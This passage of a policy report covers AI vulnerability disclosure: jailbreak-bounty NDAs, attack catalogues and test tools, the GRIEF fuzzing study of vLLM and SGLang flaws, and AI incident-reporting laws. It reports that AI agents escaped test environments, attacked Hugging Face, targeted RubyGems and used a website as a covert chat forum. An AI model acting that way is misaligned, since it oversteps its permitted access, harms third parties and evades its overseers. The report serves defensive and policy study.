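- **Does the secrecy end?** An embargo should have a date or end with a repair. The NDA in Anthropic's biological bounty covers even resolved jailbreaks, so it fails this test unless the company consents.
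- **Does it cover only what an attacker needs?** The narrower NDA that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, limited to full prompts and harmful outputs, would pass.
- **Do other defenders get the details?** A company that warns neither the government nor other affected developers is protecting mainly itself.
- **Has anyone tested the danger?** The British institute did this when it had engineers work from its paper. A company could give a planned paper to outside experts and see how far they get.
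- **Does it treat good and bad news alike?** A company that publishes the attacks its model resisted and withholds those that succeeded is choosing by result. So is one that publishes attacks on rivals' models but not on its own.

A third motive for withholding results is to protect trade secrets. The paper that showed GPT-3.5's size could be stolen did not publish the number. Revealing that the theft was possible was embarrassing for OpenAI anyway, so withholding the number mainly protected a trade secret, and users lost little as a result.

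The last test is the hardest to apply, because outsiders can't count papers that never appeared. A company could solve this by registering every attack study with an independent reviewer when the work begins. The company would record why it delayed or blocked a study and set a date to reconsider. The reviewer would read the withheld papers and publish yearly totals, including how many concerned the company's own products and how many the company released once the flaw was fixed.

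Too much secrecy can also backfire. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that researchers may publish vulnerabilities when a vendor threatens them or breaks its promises to them, and cite an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities. Some people who find jailbreaks already post them on social media rather than sign an NDA, which gives attackers the full method with no embargo.

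## How attack findings reach practitioners

A bank's or hospital's security staff don't usually learn about AI attacks from research papers. They get the information in shorter forms that fit their daily work, and each has its own editors and its own way in:

| Channel | Who maintains it | How a finding gets in | How often it changes | What security staff do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques | MITRE | Anyone can propose a technique, defence or case study | Monthly | Plan defences and exercises |
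| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | NIST, with academic and industry co-authors | The authors draw on published research | Editions in January 2024 and March 2025 | Describe risks in shared terms |
| OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications | A volunteer community | Experts vote, and OWASP checks the vote against incidents | Editions in 2023, 2025 and 2026 | Decide what to check first |
| PyRIT, a test tool | Microsoft's AI red team | Developers contribute code on GitHub | When a new version is ready | Attack their own systems |
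| CVE entries | Hundreds of numbering authorities | A finder or vendor submits a flaw | Continuously | Find and update affected software |

The University of Maryland's GRIEF study shows how well these channels work. Its best-documented finding received a CVE number and then became the subject of a dispute.

### What GRIEF found

Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang save computing power by processing many users' requests together and keeping intermediate results in a memory area called the KV cache. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a tool that looks for failures caused by this sharing. Each test input is a timetable that sets when each request arrives, how long it is and whether the user cancels it. GRIEF runs the timetable on a live engine and checks for slow, wrong or missing answers. It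 then changes the timing or combines two timetables, and tries again.

The team ran GRIEF for eight hours on each engine and examined three of the results in detail:

- An attacker's request changed another user's answer. A model running alone solved a school arithmetic problem correctly in all ten trials, answering 87. With the attacker's request running alongside, it answered 63 all ten times.
- One client, sending one permitted request at a time, nearly stopped a vLLM server for everyone else. Before the attack, a typical user waited 12 milliseconds for an answer to begin. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 requests got even the start of an answer, typically after 19 seconds.
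- A mixture of ordinary requests crashed SGLang in about ten seconds, although the engine could handle each kind on its own.

By May, the team had found 15 flaws and received two CVE numbers. By July, according to Brachfeld, it had found one more flaw and received two more CVE numbers.

### ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy

ATLAS arranges techniques by the stage of an attack, so a bank can check its customer chatbot's defences at each stage. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Its 16 contributors included JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group and HCA Healthcare, so some of ATLAS's users also help to write it. MITRE has also started writing playbooks that defenders can use to imitate attacks, beginning with prompt injection against an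 organisation's chatbot.

MITRE ATLAS gives each technique a maturity label. In its *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research setting. GRIEF's attacks would start at this level if someone submitted them. A hospital with a small security team could filter out such techniques and deal with proven threats first. This is sensible, but the hospital may then not look at a research attack until someone has used it outside research.

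MITRE is also adding AI attacks to ATT&CK, its general catalogue, which many security teams already use for other threats. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-focused techniques among October's additions.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* report names and classifies attacks. The March 2025 edition sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal: making the system unavailable, corrupting its output, extracting private information or getting it to assist with misuse. GRIEF's slowdown belongs to the first group, and the wrong answer belongs to the second. A hospital can use these terms in a contract with a supplier so that both agree on which attacks the supplier must test for.

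The first three goals closely match the kinds of damage the CVE system recognises, but misuse, which includes most jailbreaks, has no counterpart there.

### The OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit known for its free guidance on web security, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. A security manager who has never worked with AI can use it to decide where to begin. SC Media reports that prompt injection is still first in the 2026 edition, published in August, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Excessive agency means giving an AI system more tools or permissions than it can safely use.

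Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the new edition kept all ten categories but reordered eight of them. OWASP released a separate list for AI agents in December 2025.

OWASP compared its experts' vote with a collection of real incidents for the first time. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the collection contained 7,714 incidents and that the ranking is still based mainly on the vote, although the incident data differed from it in places. In OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says the vote and the data match most clearly on the risk of excessive agency. Zenity benefits from this conclusion because it sells security for AI agents, but others could easily expose a dishonest reading by checking it against the published guide.

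GRIEF's slowdown fits the sixth category, unbounded consumption, which covers attacks that use up a system's resources. The wrong answers are harder to classify. They resemble misinformation, the seventh category, but a hospital that looked for the cause in the model would miss the fault in the engine. Brachfeld writes that when serving software corrupts an answer, users often assume the model made it up. Incident collections probably undercount such failures as a result.

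### PyRIT and other test tools

A test tool lets security staff try an attack without reading the paper behind it. In PyRIT, one such tool, the tester chooses a system to attack and a set of prompts. PyRIT can rewrite the prompts, for instance by translating or encoding them, before sending them. A scoring component, often another language model, then judges whether each attack succeeded. Once someone has added a published jailbreak method to PyRIT, a bank, for example, can run that method against its own chatbot after every update.

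PyRIT mainly tests a system's answers, so a bank could run thousands of jailbreaks without noticing that its engine mixes up requests under heavy load. GRIEF tests for such faults. Zhao and colleagues planned to release the tool but withhold the exact request patterns that trigger unrepaired flaws. A hospital could then test its own engine if it has a spare server with a suitable chip and someone who can interpret the results. Many hospitals don't have both and will depend on their suppliers to run such tests.

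### From a GitHub report to a CVE number

VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CVE numbering authority, assigned the wrong-answer bug the number CVE-2026-7141. A user called Zyz3366 (2026) submitted the bug on 9 April, VulDB accepted it 17 days later, and the CVE entry appeared on 27 April.

The submission linked to a public report on GitHub, and the CVE entry labels that link as an exploit. Zhao and colleagues left the exact trigger out of their paper to avoid helping attackers. This probably achieved little, because anyone could follow the link from the CVE entry.

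Two other entries probably come from the same study. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026) credits the same user with reporting a way to slow down vLLM. OSV's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026) describes an SGLang crash in the same version and component as the crash in the paper. Both entries appeared while a proposed fix was still awaiting the maintainers' approval.

Infrastructure bugs suit the CVE system because staff can learn from an entry which software to look for and what to do about it. For example, OSV lists a vLLM flaw, published in August 2026, that could send one user's result to another. The entry gives the cause, a calculation that produced a number too large for the space allotted to it, and lists version 0.27.0 as the fix. A hospital can search its servers for vLLM, check the version and upgrade if needed.

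When researchers report a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot, a hospital that uses it has no affected software to find or upgrade, because only the developer can repair the model. A hospital that runs a downloadable model itself can add a filter or switch models, but there is seldom a patch to install.

### Whether the knowledge arrives

Researchers have long complained that academics study attacks that real attackers don't use. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) makes this complaint. Many academic attacks rely on gradients, which show how each small change to an input would affect a model's output, but an outsider usually can't calculate them without a copy of the model. The paper found that criminals were getting past a commercial phishing detector with much simpler tricks, such as altering a company's logo.

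Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They found that all six types of attack they examined could apply to systems in use, but that researchers often assumed the attacker knew more than a real one would.

Language models have since narrowed this gap. Prompt injection needs only text, and Microsoft's red team found that simple methods often work as well as sophisticated ones. ATLAS's maturity labels and OWASP's incident data also help staff distinguish laboratory attacks from those that criminals use.

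GRIEF's attacker needs only an ordinary user's access, which is much more realistic than needing a copy of the model, but attackers may not bother to try it. On 30 August, the EPSS estimate in GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) gave about a 0.3% chance that attackers would exploit the wrong-answer bug within 30 days. A hospital with more urgent flaws would be right to fix those first.

Neither study measures whether today's security staff hear about new attacks, and both predate the rapid spread of AI agents. OWASP's 2026 vote is more recent, but it reflects the concerns of a community of AI security specialists, who are likely to know far more than a typical hospital's staff. A more useful survey would pick a few published flaws and ask staff at organisations that run the affected software whether they had heard of the flaws and what they did in response.

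### Findings without an entry

As of July, 12 of GRIEF's 16 findings had no CVE number. The team had more requests pending in May, so some may have received numbers later. A hospital that relies on a scanner to match its software against CVE entries won't get a warning about findings without a number.

Jailbreaks are even more likely to go unrecorded, since most vendors' reporting policies don't mention AI flaws. FLARE-AI makes reports easier to submit, but the recipients still decide what to publish. ATLAS and OWASP may include the general technique, which is enough for planning, but a bank can't use it to determine whether its own chatbot is vulnerable.

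### Entries that mislead their readers

Suppose a hospital runs vLLM as part of a Red Hat product and looks up CVE-2026-7141. It could find several incompatible accounts:

| Source | What it tells the hospital |
|---|---|
| Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7141* | Moderate impact, three affected products and no suitable workaround |
| SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-7141* | An attacker can run their own code on the server |
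| Kodem's *CVE-2026-7141* | Low severity, fixed in version 0.19.1 |
| GCVE's copy of the CVE entry, updated 25 August | Disputed, and the proposed patch didn't work |

SentinelOne describes the bug as allowing code execution, which would make it an emergency, but the CVE entry doesn't mention this. Kodem's advice to patch is more understandable because it repeats the version of the entry that MITRE published in April. A hospital that followed this advice could believe it had solved the problem.

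The dispute is about whether the bug exists. An unnamed third party, quoted in the updated entry, argues that vLLM is behaving as expected. The engine groups requests into batches, and batches of different shapes go through slightly different calculations. Tiny rounding differences can change which word the model outputs.

Zhao and colleagues tried to rule this out. GRIEF discards a difference if the two competing words were almost equally likely. The victim's answers also stayed the same when an ordinary request ran alongside, and the researchers count all seven findings in this category as confirmed by the engines' developers. However, the attacker's request may have created a batch shape that the ordinary one didn't. The wrong answers were also the same whichever of three unrelated texts the attacker sent. This fits the rounding explanation rather well, because different leftover data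 would probably have caused different mistakes.

A fairly simple experiment could help settle the matter, because vLLM has a setting that makes results independent of how the engine groups requests. If the model still answers 63 with that setting on, rounding is unlikely to be the cause. If it answers 87, the third party is probably right. Even then, an attacker who can make answers less accurate may still be a problem for a hospital.

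The privacy risk is also unclear. Zyz3366 warned that one user's data could appear word for word in another's response, but Zhao and colleagues found that the bug didn't behave like a direct leak of text. Brachfeld's report that private prompts had appeared in other users' sessions may refer to a different finding.

Vendors often reject reports about models by saying that the behaviour is expected, and this case shows that the same argument can arise over a bug in the surrounding software. A CVE number means that someone has recorded a claim, but it doesn't guarantee that the claim is correct. Before acting on a copied entry, hospital staff should check the current version and the supplier's advice.

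### Flaws without a fix

Sometimes practitioners get a clear warning but have no patch to install. On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC published a notice about six other flaws in SGLang. One lets an attacker run commands on the server without logging in, and another lets an attacker copy the model's weights if the operator hasn't set up access keys. CERT/CC had tried without success to coordinate with the maintainers, and no patches existed.

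The notice was still useful because it told operators, such as hospitals, how to protect themselves without waiting for the maintainers. They could keep SGLang away from untrusted networks, switch off functions they didn't need and change one unsafe default setting.

According to Zyz3366's submission to VulDB (2026), vLLM's documentation already warned that one of the settings involved in GRIEF's slowdown attack could be dangerous, but it didn't make clear that permitted values could still cut off other users. An operator who knows this can set a lower limit.

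A hospital could guard against the wrong-answer bug by running its most sensitive services on an engine that outsiders can't use, because the attack only works if the attacker shares the engine. This would take more computing power, but it would keep an attacker's requests away from patients' data whichever side of the dispute is right.

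## What the law requires developers to report

A government testing institute can only ask a developer about a flaw, while a regulator can demand an answer and penalise a company that doesn't give one. Laws in the EU, China and three American states give regulators this power over some security problems, although New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Most of these laws apply only after serious harm or a real attack, so they exclude many of the flaws researchers find.

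| Law | What triggers a report | First deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
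| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are using, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warnings to affected users | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services | Anonymous yearly totals | $1 million per violation |
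| New York's RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | Combined figures, plus audit summaries from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
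| China's vulnerability rule | Any security vulnerability in a network product | 2 days | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Repair advice for users | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law |

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, including the leading models, is presumed to carry this risk. According to CSET, these companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

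The Code of Practice explains how to do this in more detail. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts the Code as a way to show compliance. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* counts the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as such a breach. The deadlines come from the Code, although BCLP attributes them to the Act. A company that hasn't signed must report "without undue delay", which is easier to dispute than a fixed number of days.

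Signatories also promise to protect their models from theft until they publish the weights or securely delete them. The European Commission exempts a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little, but it will cover more models as downloadable ones improve.

Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the Code must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. The Code also expects qualified outside evaluators to test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has looked for evaluators and found none. Only a few dozen organisations in the world do evaluations, so companies may be able to use the second exception fairly often. The AI Office has also asked experts about evaluators who work inside a developer, in the European Commission's *Call for participants*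 for a workshop on the subject.

### The Commission's first requests

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now require a developer to hand over documents and, if these are not enough, it can evaluate the model.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so his date is probably more reliable. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor the use of their models. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data.

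Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests after the AI Office decided that the documents they had volunteered about their escaped agents were insufficient. Constantin (2026) relays this report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* but notes that The Next Web hadn't verified it. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the subjects of the requests without naming the companies. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape.

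It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Many lawyers therefore think it doesn't apply. A Commission official told Euronews that it could apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

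The official's reading seems more sensible as policy. Developers often switch off safeguards for tests, so a model can be more dangerous before release than afterwards. The break-in at Hugging Face was also real, whatever the model's stage of development. But a court would have to decide whether the wording of the Act supports this reading.

OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, so these requests are the clearest case so far of a regulator following up a reported AI incident. As of October, the Commission had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a penalty.

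### Software vulnerability laws in the EU and China

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has imposed reporting duties on companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix is available. For a severe security incident, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

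This law covers a coding assistant that customers install on their computers, but generally not a chatbot that people use only through a website. A desktop app that sends every question to a hosted model is harder to classify. The law treats remote processing as part of a product if the manufacturer designed the processing and the product can't perform one of its functions without it, so some hosted models may be covered through their apps.

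China's rule, which dates from September 2021, is broader because it also covers vulnerabilities that no attacker has used. A company that supplies software or network equipment in China must report a vulnerability to the ministry within two days of learning about it. The state may therefore know about the flaw long before a patch exists. This raises the same worry about spying as the NSA's role in the American clearing house, but reporting to the clearing house is voluntary.

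The Chinese rule also bars researchers from giving unpublished details of a vulnerability to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. A researcher in Shanghai who found a flaw in several companies' inference engines could tell each company, but sending the details to CERT/CC for coordination would probably break the rule.

The ministry has penalised a company over reporting at least once. In December 2021 it suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told it about Log4Shell. An Alibaba engineer had reported the flaw to the software's maintainers, as finders are expected to do under coordinated disclosure.

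### Three American state laws with one definition

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heavier duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois have adopted very similar rules. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically. It has to be one of the following:

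- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

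California's lawmakers set this high threshold deliberately. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited some of these categories to incidents that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet the threshold. KQED, a public broadcaster, reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, since OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception. They think it would be harder to show that the incident materially increased catastrophic risk, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

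Their main objection is that the definition assumes an investigation comes before the report. A developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or what the incident implies about future risk, until someone has investigated. But the point of a report is to let the authorities decide whether to investigate.

Incident reports may give the state little detail. The California Legislature requires them to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports. The state exempts the reports from its public records law, though officials may share them with the governor, legislators and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

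Large developers also have to send California confidential summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are normally due every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state could learn from them about dangerous behaviour that hasn't hurt anyone, which it can't learn from the incident reports. State lawmakers told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that it was unclear whether companies were following the law. OpenAI has publicly called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

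New York's main change shortens the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer therefore can't wait until it is certain before reporting.

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will also require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law. The auditor must explain each failure and recommend improvements. Law firms differ in how they describe the publication requirement. Skadden writes that the developer must publish a redacted report with a summary within 30 days and send the report to the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions only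 a published summary, with the report itself going to the state on request. A redacted report would be more useful to outside researchers than a summary alone, because they could see which failures the auditor found and what evidence it used.

In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Accenture, which works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools, might therefore be unable to audit Anthropic there. The audits in the White House accord, by contrast, are voluntary.

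A federal law could change much of this. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois must list any federal rules at least as strict as its own, so companies can comply with those instead. New York can also accept federal standards for incident reports.

### A theft discovered on Monday morning

Suppose that at 9 am on Monday 11 January 2027, a large American developer learns that attackers have copied the weights of its best model. The developer sells the model in the EU, has signed the Code of Practice and offers a coding app that customers install. As far as it knows, the theft hasn't led to any injuries.

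| Law | What the developer must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the Code | Send the AI Office a first report | By Saturday 16 January |
| | Send updates until the incident is resolved | At least every four weeks; by 13 February if the first report went in on 16 January |
| | Send a final report | Within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Nothing, unless the theft also endangers the app's users | If it does, by 9 am on Tuesday, with a fuller notification by 9 am on Thursday |
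| California | Nothing, unless the theft results in death or injury | If it does, by Tuesday 26 January |
| New York and Illinois | Nothing, unless the theft results in death or injury | If it does, by 9 am on Thursday 14 January |
| China | Nothing, unless the thieves used a flaw in a product that the developer supplies there | If they did, by Wednesday 13 January |

The conditional deadlines are calculated as if the developer learned the extra fact on the same Monday morning. The Cyber Resilience Act might apply, for example, if the thieves had also taken the secret key the developer uses to sign its app's updates, because they could then send customers a malicious update that looked genuine.

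The only certain deadline for reporting a theft of model weights is in European law. The developer's home state might never learn of the theft, even if the weights were worth billions of dollars and gave a hostile government a model without safeguards. California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger doesn't solve this, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft counts as one only after somebody is hurt. By then it may be too late to recover the weights or warn likely victims.

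If the thieves also took customers' personal data, ordinary data breach laws would apply, with their own rules on whom to notify and by when. The developer could also choose to call the police or the US testing centre, which would probably be wise because the state laws don't require it to tell anyone who could help.

### The same Monday with a jailbreak

Suppose instead that a researcher emails the developer a universal jailbreak that gets instructions for biological weapons from the same model. Nobody has stolen anything, and there is no sign that anyone has misused the jailbreak.

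Almost no reporting deadlines apply to a jailbreak that a researcher finds through good-faith testing. The jailbreak hasn't caused a serious incident under the AI Act or a critical safety incident under the state laws. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require a report either, because a good-faith test doesn't count as exploitation by an attacker. China's rule doesn't depend on exploitation, but it is unclear whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability in a network product. It is similarly unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability in the CVE system.

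Under the Code, the developer must still update the risk report it gave the AI Office if the jailbreak seriously undermines its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. The developer makes that judgement itself, at least at first. Anthropic has promised to notify US officials promptly of significant jailbreaks, but that promise isn't a legal duty.

For most jailbreaks, the researcher's deadline and the developer's disclosure policy determine what happens next. This is defensible for minor jailbreaks, since regulators would learn little from thousands of reports of models telling rude jokes. It is harder to defend when a jailbreak gets a model to help with biological weapons, because the laws would require a report only after someone had used the jailbreak to cause serious harm. For example, if criminals used a jailbroken model to shut down a power grid, a signatory would have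 two days to report it after learning that its model was involved.

### Whether reporting duties discourage companies from looking

Reporting duties can expose incidents that a company would rather keep quiet. A European Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The duties may have encouraged this, although both companies were about to publish the incidents anyway.

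Other incidents became public without a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had not filed a report after its agents targeted RubyGems, an online repository of software packages, in May. Independent security researchers revealed the incident. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a vulnerability. OpenAI also didn't report a case in which its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum.

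Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly. That is possible, but the Act doesn't make the threshold clear, and OpenAI may have been right that neither case met it. The larger problem is that the company decides whether a case meets the threshold before the regulator has seen any evidence.

A strict reporting duty could also discourage companies from investigating. A company has to report only what it knows, so one that never checks its test records will have fewer incidents to report. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs. A company that feared fines and bad publicity might have checked fewer. Illinois's "reasonable belief" rule stops a developer from ignoring evidence it already has, but doesn't require it to search for more.

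Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law requires companies to report the results of their risk assessments but sets no minimum standard for those assessments, a company can report less by doing a weaker assessment or none. They recommend minimum standards, along with anonymous or combined reports so that a company doesn't suffer for finding a problem. GovAI would also require reports of near misses, specify which records developers must keep, and try out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.

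In NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a May workshop, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. A company might not warn a rival about a jailbreak if doing so also meant filing a report with a regulator. The Forum also objects to deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. Its members have an interest in keeping these duties light because they would have to meet them, but both concerns are reasonable.

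Lawmakers can deal with the second concern by asking for a brief notice before the analysis, as the Cyber Resilience Act does. The first concern is harder to address. An exemption for shared information would encourage companies to warn each other, but if it were too broad, a company could tell its rivals about a serious incident and then claim that it no longer had to report it. A narrower rule could protect sharing without changing the company's duty to report the incident.

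These are still mostly untested arguments, and nobody appears to have measured whether AI companies search less thoroughly when they have to report what they find. The new state laws won't provide a clean test, because they will all cover the same few large developers at once, leaving no similar companies to compare them with. Researchers could still ask each developer how many test runs it reviewed before and after January 2027, and how many problems it found per thousand runs reviewed. If the number of reviews fell while the models became more capable, that would be a strong reason to make the reviews themselves compulsory.
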